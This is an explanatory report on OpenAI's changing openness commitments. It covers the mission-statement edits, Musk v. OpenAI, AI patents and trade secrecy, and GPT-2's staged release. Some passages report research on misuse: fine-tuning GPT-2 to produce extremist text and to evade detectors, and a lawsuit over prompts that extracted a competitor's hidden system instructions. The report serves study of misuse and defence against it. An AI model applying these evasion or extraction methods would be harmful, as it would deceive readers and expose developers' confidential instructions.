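The shared-benefits reading fits the official documents much less well. Eight months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI told the IRS that sharing research was central to its mission, and the passages quoted by the Associated Press contain no time limit. The certificate refers to open-sourcing technology, which means sharing the technology itself rather than just its benefits. Donors, job applicants and tax officials could read these documents, or ask to, but had no access to the founders' private emails.

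The reason Sutskever gave for becoming less open was that a dangerous group might use the research. His email doesn't support keeping results secret to protect a product from competitors, so anyone who cites it to defend a later decision has to show that safety was the reason for that decision.

A promise of shared benefits is also hard to break, because any company with a popular free product can say it is keeping that promise. Sutskever's version concerned benefits "after its built", so nobody could check it until AGI existed.

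OpenAI publicly promised to share its science, with vague exceptions that its founders privately expected to grow. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the public promise had little reason to expect the company's later secrecy, although the word "safely" in the announcement was a hint.

### How OpenAI reworded the promise

An American charity must describe its mission on its tax return every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's wording from its returns for 2016 to 2024. He notes that the description has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

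In its first tax returns, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It had used nearly the same words in its 2017 registration with California. OpenAI dropped the sentence from its return for 2018. Gioino (2026) checked the filings for *Fortune* and reported the same sequence in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

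The deletion is hard to date exactly because charities file their returns after the year has ended. OpenAI's return for 2024, for example, came out in November 2025. OpenAI may therefore have deleted the sentence in 2019, when it first withheld a model, rather than in 2018.

OpenAI kept the language of shared benefits in its tax returns for longer than that of shared science. Through the return for 2023, it still wrote that the benefits of AI should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In the return for 2024, six returns after it dropped the language of shared science, OpenAI cut the mission to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its restructuring announcement, quoted by Gioino, the company said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

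OpenAI also amended the certificate in April 2020. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the new purpose, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The letter does not discuss what happened to the open-source clause.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short list of principles for pursuing its mission. In it, OpenAI said publicly much of what Sutskever had written privately two years before. OpenAI was still publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

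The Charter was stronger than the 2015 announcement in one respect. After OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it required investors and employees to sign agreements that the subsidiary's duty to the Charter came before their financial interests. On publishing, however, the Charter mostly forecast that OpenAI would publish less, so OpenAI could not breach it just by publishing less. Anyone holding OpenAI to the Charter on this point could ask only whether it was withholding work for the reasons it had given.

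The Charter gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Fifteen months later, OpenAI also accepted a commercial restriction when it gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of its models and agreed not to open-source that model during the year.

OpenAI's most recent statement is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. Altman lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a commitment to publish research, code or models. Democratization is the closest to the old promise. Altman uses it to mean giving everyone access to AI and having democratic processes, rather than AI laboratories alone, make the key decisions about it. Users get access to services, but the text does not mention other researchers' need to see how the systems work.

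Altman does promise that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He also says the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was misplaced in retrospect, but he doesn't conclude that OpenAI should release the weights of its current models.

OpenAI has not renounced openness altogether. In another statement, it wrote, "We want to open source very capable models." The downloadable GPT-OSS models of August 2025 partly fulfilled this aim, though open weights fall short of full open source. Like the 2015 phrase "will seek to", the statement expresses a wish, and it leaves the timing and the choice of models to OpenAI.

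### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left the board in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on a new structure, and he later started a competing company, xAI. He first sued OpenAI in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June without explanation. He filed a new case in August, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would hand over tens of millions of dollars without one. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". The judge at first left it to a trial to decide whether the two sides had formed a binding contract anyway. In October 2025, when she required Musk to choose among his claims, he dropped the one for breach of an implied contract and kept one for unjust enrichment,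 the claim that a defendant has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning itself into a for-profit, closed-source business. Someone who gives money to a charity for a particular purpose can create such a trust, and the charity must then use the money for that purpose. A claimant has to show that the donor intended to create a trust, that there was property for it to hold and that its purpose was charitable.

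OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's claims before trial, arguing that a donor like Musk had no right to sue and that he had never specified a purpose for his gifts. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026, reproduced by FindLaw), she held that donors who set up a charitable trust may enforce it, and that Musk kept this right even though he had paid through intermediaries.

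She called the evidence on the purpose unclear. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her summary of Musk's case that he had attached two terms to his money: "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". She found both consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, and asks only whether there is something for a trial to decide, so she did not find that OpenAI had made or broken such a promise.

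The pre-trial record contains several documents about openness, including an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott read OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018 and wondered whether its big donors knew of them. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in founding OpenAI, so his email is evidence of how an informed outsider understood the organization, not of what Musk and Altman had agreed.

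Musk's own statements both supported and weakened his case. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". The remark supports his claim that he cared about openness, but it also shows that he had noticed the change almost four years before he filed the August 2024 suit. OpenAI could also point to his "Yup" and to his early 2018 proposal to attach the laboratory to Tesla as its "cash cow", which is hard to reconcile with insisting on open-source research.

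Much of the other evidence concerned the second of Musk's terms, that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. The order quotes at length from private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried about assuring Musk that the nonprofit structure would last.

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and the founders and other witnesses testified for two weeks. In closing, the lawyers argued mainly about whom to believe. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's side told jurors they could not find for OpenAI unless they trusted Altman. The defence answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman's account, and that nothing corroborated Musk's.

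On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner. The jurors decided in less than two hours and gave no reasons, but Musk's "opposite of open" remark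 came eleven months before the August 2021 cut-off.

Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had held Musk's money in trust, whether openness was one of the terms, or whether OpenAI had broken it. The Decoder (2026) confirms that they answered only the questions about timing. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk was right that the jury had not reached the merits, but that does not mean he would have won on them.

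By mid-August 2026 Musk had not filed that appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary that cites the court's docket, explains that a party can normally appeal only when a court has finished with the whole case, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which would let him appeal at once, but she had not done so when the commentary appeared. News reports in the summer of an appeal by Musk's company xAI concern a different lawsuit, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

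The case could also end in a settlement. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, as mediator. MLex (2026) reports that his brief covers every claim without a final judgment, which appears to include those the jury found were filed too late.

If Musk appeals, he is unlikely to win. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, says that appeals over filing deadlines rarely succeed because a deadline is usually a clear rule. Even a win would probably only send the claims back to the trial court, which would have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

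State attorneys general could pursue the question without Musk, since they can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. In 2025, when OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control over its business, *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton. They listed six safeguards to preserve, including the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI and limits on investors' profits, but did not list publishing research or open-sourcing technology.

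## Were patents in AI ever shared?

In its founding announcement in December 2015, OpenAI also promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" (OpenAI, 2015). Anyone can read a published patent, so the promise meant something only if OpenAI would also let others use its inventions.

OpenAI had no patents at the time. Larger companies had many but seldom sued over machine-learning methods. In practice, researchers could therefore use most methods freely, though usually without any legal right to do so.

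### What a patent does

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. To get one, an inventor must describe something new, useful and not obvious in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. The patent office publishes the description, usually 18 months after the application. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing and applies only in the country that granted it.

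The numbered claims at the end of a patent define what the owner controls. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) explains that a product or method infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists. A rival who leaves out one feature may therefore avoid infringing. Inventors do not have to include their code, so a patent can teach other researchers less than a good paper does.

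A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to apply for protection, which can last indefinitely. But the owner can act only against people who obtain or use the secret improperly. A rival who works out the same method independently may use it, and might even patent it.

### Google's patents on dropout and the Transformer

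A neural network can "overfit", meaning it learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Dropout is a simple remedy that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example, so that the units cannot depend too heavily on one another. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) described the method in the free journal JMLR.

Google applied for a US patent on dropout in August 2013 and received it on 2 August 2016. The first claim of *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016) covers training a layered network in which some units have a set probability of being disabled for each training case. One of the inventors, Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote OpenAI's promise to share its patents. Google obtained two more patents under the same title, in July 2019 and April 2021.

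Google also patented parts of the Transformer. It applied for one US patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), in September 2019 and received it on 21 July 2020. Its eight inventors also wrote "Attention Is All You Need". The patent's abstract describes a system that turns one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation, using an encoder network that reads the whole input first.

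OpenAI's GPT models use only the decoder half of the original encoder-decoder design, the part that writes the output. Google filed a separate application for the decoder-only version, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*, with Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) as the inventors. A patent on "the Transformer" therefore does not automatically cover every model of that type, because its coverage depends on its exact claims. Google was still adding to this group of patents in January 2024, when it filed another application under the original title.

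### Why patent owners seldom sued

Large companies collected patents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Calvin and Leung (2020) explain in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that a company that sues a rival can expect the rival to sue back. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each sell so many products that an opponent with many patents can probably find one to use against them. Suzanne Michel, a senior patent lawyer at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013 and said that no company could opt out of it.

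When reporters asked about their AI patent filings in 2018, Google and DeepMind said they "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". Facebook said only that its filings did not indicate current or future plans. A company that holds patents defensively can deter lawsuits by threatening to countersue, but that threat does not deter "patent trolls", firms that own patents but sell no products.

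Some companies agreed in advance not to sue each other. In a cross-licence, two companies let each other use certain patents, as Google and the Chinese company Tencent agreed to do in 2018. A patent pool does the same for a larger group. Google belongs to pools that protect developers of the Linux and Android operating systems. These agreements share patents only among their members.

American courts also made software patents less reliable. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a patent cannot cover an abstract idea just because a computer carries it out. Google, Amazon and Facebook had urged the court to be strict, calling abstract software patents "a plague on computer-related industries". Machine-learning methods are largely mathematics, so they are vulnerable to this objection. Calvin and Leung report that the US patent office initially rejected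 more than 90% of AI-related applications in the years before their paper. Applicants can narrow their claims and try again, so the final rejection rate was lower.

In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court applied the rule to machine learning. Wright, a law student who analysed the case for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains that an inventor who uses machine learning for a familiar task has to show a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works. Dropout might pass this test because it improves training, but an owner who sues always risks having a court cancel the patent.

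Infringement can also be very hard to detect. Dropout is used during training, and a finished model's answers reveal little about whether its developer used it. The law professor Camilla Hrdy explains in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) that a method outsiders cannot readily discover may qualify as a trade secret, but for the same reason a patent owner will struggle to prove that a competitor uses it.

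Calvin and Leung found no large-scale patent litigation over broad machine-learning concepts up to early 2020, but there were smaller disputes. *Software Patents are Obsolete in the Age of AI* criticises Health Discovery Corporation for demanding royalties on the use of support vector machines, an older method of classifying data, to find biological markers of disease. The essay points out that a programmer can apply the method in two lines of code.

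### Researchers' protests

Some AI researchers object to patents on broad methods in principle because they regard the methods as mathematical truths rather than inventions. Calvin and Leung suggest that companies had a practical reason to take this objection seriously, since aggressive patenting could make it harder to recruit.

In June 2018 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attacked a batch of DeepMind patent applications in *Google Deep Mind's Bogus AI Patent Filings*, a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. One application concerned recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. Goertzel wrote that many researchers remembered teaching and programming such networks before the Web existed. He expected the patent office to reject the applications but thought that even weakened versions would help large companies dominate small ones.

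Goertzel quoted only the abstract, which describes a narrower use of these networks, predicting what an environment will look like after an action. The claims might have been even narrower. He also conceded that Google might be filing defensively, and said that DeepMind would help the field if it obtained the patents and let everyone use them.

The dropout patents caused similar alarm. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Activates ‘Dropout’ Patent, Neural Network Engineers To Be On Alert?* reported that engineers had long considered the method public property, and asked what would happen if Google enforced its rights. "Activates" is misleading, because a patent takes effect when the patent office grants it, and Google had held the first one since 2016. But the engineers were right that they could use dropout freely only as long as Google chose not to enforce its patents.

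### OpenAI's two patent pledges

When OpenAI promised in 2015 to share its patents, it published no licence, named no conditions and set no date. In a 2016 tax application quoted by ABC News, OpenAI stated that it planned to keep ownership of its intellectual property. This did not contradict the promise, but it let OpenAI decide later who could use its patents and on what terms.

Musk had made a similar promise at Tesla the year before he co-founded OpenAI. A comparison with other pledges shows how much their terms can vary:

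| Pledge | Patents covered | What the owner promised | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2005 | 500 specific patents | Not to enforce them against open-source software | Irrevocable |
| Tesla, 2014 | Tesla's patents | Not to enforce them against people who use its technology | Users must act "in good faith" |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Any it might obtain | To share them with the world | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI's patents | To use them only defensively | Others must not make or threaten claims against OpenAI, help anyone who does, or harm OpenAI or its users |

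Patent scholar Crouch (2024) contrasts IBM's pledge with OpenAI's second one, which leaves "defensively" and "harm" undefined. OpenAI published that pledge on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The current version, OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), is two short paragraphs long.

*OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), by patent lawyers at MBHB, argues that the last condition removes most of the pledge's value. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI arguably harms it, and so might a critic. The article adds that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw the pledge at any time, and that a company that buys the patents would probably not have to honour it.

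The law is less settled than MBHB suggests. American courts sometimes stop a patent owner from suing someone it misled into thinking it would not sue. In Britain, the High Court first examined a patent pledge in a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025) applies that court's approach to OpenAI's pledge and concludes that its broad conditions and lack of a stated duration make it hard for others to rely on.

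OpenAI has not published a general licence to its patents. It gives a limited one to users of its downloadable GPT-OSS models, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that includes patent rights. Those rights cover the released work and do not let a competitor use OpenAI's patents in unrelated products. OpenAI has therefore not shared its patents with the world in the ordinary sense of its 2015 promise.

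### What OpenAI has patented

The IPKat reports that the patent office had granted OpenAI nine US patents by August 2024, some within nine or ten months of filing. The process often takes three to five years. The IPKat infers that OpenAI wanted to be able to enforce its patents or bargain with them. A company that expected to be sued would also have reason to hurry, because it can countersue only with patents it already holds.

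These early patents cover ways of using language models to produce and edit text, images and code. One claim describes a system that starts with an empty prompt and a user's instructions, generates text, replaces part of it when the user gives new instructions, and uses the result to train the model further. The IPKat calls the scope of OpenAI's patents remarkably broad, although a competitor that skipped the further training would not infringe this claim.

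PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts 69 OpenAI patent families, or groups of related filings, as of July 2026. PatentVest, which sells patent services, estimates that they describe only about 35 distinct inventions. OpenAI filed 49 of the families itself, all from mid-2022 onwards. The other 20 came with its purchases of Rain, a chip designer, and Rockset, a database company. The count leaves out most applications from 2025 onwards, which the patent office had not yet published.

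Most of OpenAI's filings protect features that competitors can see. Four filings on video generation date from 14 February 2024, the day before OpenAI announced its video model, Sora. But OpenAI has also patented some training methods. In one, a small model learns from hand-labelled recordings which clicks and key presses cause which changes on a screen. It then labels a much larger collection of videos, and a second model learns from these to operate a computer.

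OpenAI shared some of its most influential research without patenting it. PatentVest cites OpenAI's work on training models from human feedback and its findings on how models improve with size. Once a method is public, nobody can normally patent it, so other laboratories could use this work without a licence from OpenAI.

### Why secrecy became the main protection

The researcher Nur Ahmed compares AI companies with drug companies, which also spend heavily on research. A drug company can usually patent a new molecule, and it can check whether a competitor has copied the molecule by buying and analysing the competitor's pill. With a patent, the company can publish its findings without giving up its market.

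A published AI training method has much weaker protection. A court may invalidate a patent on it, and a competitor can use the method on private servers without anyone noticing. The patent application also discloses the method to competitors, possibly before the patent office grants a patent. AI moves so quickly that the method may be out of date by then. AI companies therefore have good reason to patent the visible features of a product and keep its training methods secret.

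Hrdy lists training data, model architecture, weights and code among the things that trade secrecy suits better than patents. Companies can sell access to a model without revealing any of these. OpenAI and similar companies also make users accept terms that restrict reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made), according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law's summary of Hrdy's findings. Despite its patent pledge, OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts, as the law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*.

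Secrecy can fail in ways a patent cannot. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued two competitors, alleging that they had used specially worded requests to extract its model's hidden instructions. Written Description reports that OpenEvidence called these instructions a "crown jewel". Hrdy thinks a court might refuse to protect information a user can extract so easily.

Theft is another risk. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some AI companies' secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He thought spies were probably trying to steal them and asked the US government for help. A patent would have given Anthropic a legal claim against American companies that copied such code, but it would also have made the method public.

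## How did the staged release of GPT-2 work?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would misuse the larger ones. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter ten months earlier that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and it described GPT-2 as a possible early case of this. It released the other three versions over the next nine months, while its staff and outside researchers studied what people might do with them.

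### The February 2019 decision

GPT-2 is a Transformer, like the first GPT, but its full version has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI used only those whose links on the forum site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users.

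GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in the same style, sometimes coherently for more than a page. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. But it repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, while it often did badly on highly technical ones.

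OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the dataset. It listed four uses that it feared:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money

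OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could rebuild and publish the model, but expected that its decision would initially limit how many organisations could do so, giving the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

In its February announcement, OpenAI did not say that it would release the larger versions later. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the final account of the project, describes February as the first stage of that process.

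### The four stages

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Size given in early posts | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four versions; part of the training data; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues; a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
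| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; the updated report |

The sizes differ because OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) gives the exact date of the last release.

OpenAI staged the release by size because larger models generally write more coherently. It could watch how people used a weaker model before deciding on a stronger one. In May OpenAI listed some of the factors it had considered:

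- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much human help the model needed
- how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
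- the views of experts and other interested people

OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest model but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also saw demand for GPT-2, which developers had used by November to complete computer code, correct grammar and run text-based games.

When OpenAI released the third version in August, it said it planned to publish the last one in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third could change this plan. In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse and that readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the third's. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

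In these posts OpenAI never set a threshold in advance, such as a level of misuse or credibility at which it would stop. In August it wrote that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, and that current methods reached the low to mid 90s. OpenAI released the full model in November, when its best detector was about 95% accurate. Outsiders could see what OpenAI had considered, but they could not predict its decision or check it against a standard.

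After November, anyone could download all four sets of weights. The release timeline in the final report includes only part of the training data and no training code. By today's definitions, GPT-2 is therefore an open-weight model rather than an open-source one.

### The four university partners

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 while the public had only the smaller ones. Each group received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

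- **Cornell University** studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- **The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism** studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
- **The University of Oregon** developed "bias probes", prompts designed to reveal prejudiced associations in the model's answers.
- **The University of Texas at Austin** studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on specialised material, and whether a detector for one language model works on another.

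According to Solaiman and colleagues, partners signed an agreement that let them use GPT-2 only for approved internal research. They could not pass the model on or sell anything based on it, and they had to report progress every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partners'.

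These terms let OpenAI veto research into the dangers of its own product on safety grounds, and OpenAI would decide what those grounds were. The partners do not seem to have softened their results, since Cornell found that GPT-2 fooled readers and Middlebury found that it could produce extremist propaganda. But a university that wanted full independence would have had good reason to refuse the terms.

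OpenAI released the last model before all the partners had finished. The final report includes results from Cornell and Middlebury, but describes only what Oregon and Texas were working on. OpenAI also ran its own preliminary bias tests, reading at least 100 outputs for each prompt. GPT-2 usually made "the criminal" a man and often associated God with Christianity. The results for gender, race and religion did not differ significantly between the two largest models, so they gave little reason to hold back only the largest.

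### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divide the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers:

| Tier | Who they are | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill, few resources | People acting from ideology or curiosity | Some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May; those involved showed little technical understanding |
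| Moderate skill | Programmers able to build a harmful product, such as a spam tool | Interfaces for running GPT-2 on Reddit and the chat service Discord, but little immediate risk of a finished malicious product |
| "Advanced persistent threats" | Skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers | Very little, because such groups are hard to observe |

OpenAI found a few explicit public plans to misuse GPT-2 but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. It attributed most of the early discussion of misuse to press coverage of the February announcement. People later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing the software to do it. It was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably without a person checking them.

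This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2 on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about the third tier, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive, because state-sponsored groups do not plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but do not say which ones or why. They add that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering such groups and relied partly on its outside partners for this.

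The monitoring had two further limits. OpenAI was watching for plans and code, so it could easily miss someone who generated a few hundred posts and published them under false names. The public also had only the smaller models until November, so the absence of visible misuse was indirect evidence about the largest model, the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release.

### Cornell's credibility surveys

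Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, who ran a group called Politiwatch, tested whether readers would believe news stories generated by GPT-2. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. They recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first round, the researchers picked the most convincing stories by hand, as a propagandist might, and discarded obvious failures, such as one that changed subject from North Korea to Easter cake. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's version credible, compared with 83% for the real article. In the final report, the figure was about 66% for hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for those from the two larger models. The larger models'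 scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of real *Times* articles.

Hand-picked stories show a model's best output, but a large disinformation campaign would probably use stories that nobody had checked. For a later round, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models. A short program removed advertisements and unfinished sentences, and about 200 people per model each read a different story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

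| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the largest produced slightly more stories that readers rated very highly. OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the full model because the increase was small.

The larger increase, from 355 million to 774 million, was measured too late to affect a decision. According to the methods *Appendix* (2020) to the published study, the researchers ran this round on 16 and 17 October, after OpenAI had released the 774 million model in August. Comparing each model only with the one before it can also make every step look small, even if the last model is much more capable than the first.

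This round compared the models only with one another, not with human journalists, because it did not include a real article. All the stories were about the same event. In their comments, some readers noted errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. One objected that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody mentioned that a machine might have written the story.

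*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports all the experiments, including one with stories about immigration. Readers were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but reading it did little to change their policy views. The paper discloses Miles Brundage's job at OpenAI and the early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research herself.

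The weak effect on opinions is only partly reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, tried to strengthen views people already held. Kreps and McCain thought the most likely misuse of GPT-2 was imitating partisan websites, or producing so much noise that citizens stopped paying attention. A survey in which each person reads one story cannot measure either effect.

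### Middlebury's study of extremist text

Middlebury's researchers studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of texts. Fine-tuning changes the model's style and subject matter at a small fraction of the cost of building a new one. Anyone with the weights can do it, so each stage of the release gave the public a more capable model to adapt.

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected writings and speeches from four extremist ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and used each copy to generate about 50 longer texts from the same opening phrase. To see whether the generated texts matched the ideology, they compared the most distinctive words in each set and checked whether software could sort the texts by topic.

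The four sets separated fairly clearly, and each copy picked up the vocabulary of its sources. In one lapse, the white supremacist version produced several lines arguing against Christianity, probably because one of its source texts quoted such arguments to rebut them.

Newhouse and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could produce text with a consistent ideology, but not that the text would recruit anyone. Word counts and topic sorting do not measure persuasion, and the researchers had not yet run their planned survey of experts and ordinary readers. They also did not compare the cost of this method with the cost of copying existing propaganda, which extremists already had in large quantities.

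Two of them later tested GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and found it significantly better at producing extremist text (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*).

### Detecting GPT-2's text

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if websites could reliably recognise and block its text. OpenAI therefore tested several detectors. Its main tests used equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, so random guessing would score 50%.

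How easily software could recognise GPT-2's text depended on how the model picked each word from the likely candidates, which the user can adjust. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely words makes the text more predictable and easier to recognise.

| Detector | Text it had to recognise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts words and word pairs | 124 million model, any word allowed | 88% |
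| Same | 1.5 billion model, any word allowed | 74% |
| Same | 124 million model, 40 likeliest words | 97% |
| Same | 1.5 billion model, 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| GPT-2 itself, judging how probable a text is | GPT-2 text, 40 likeliest words | 83–85% |
| Detector based on the original GPT-2 | GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews | 76% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text | 1.5 billion model | About 95% |

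Text from larger models was harder to detect, and fine-tuning helped a user evade a detector that had not been trained on the altered model's output. Short texts were also hard to detect. The RoBERTa detector exceeded 90% accuracy only when texts reached about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

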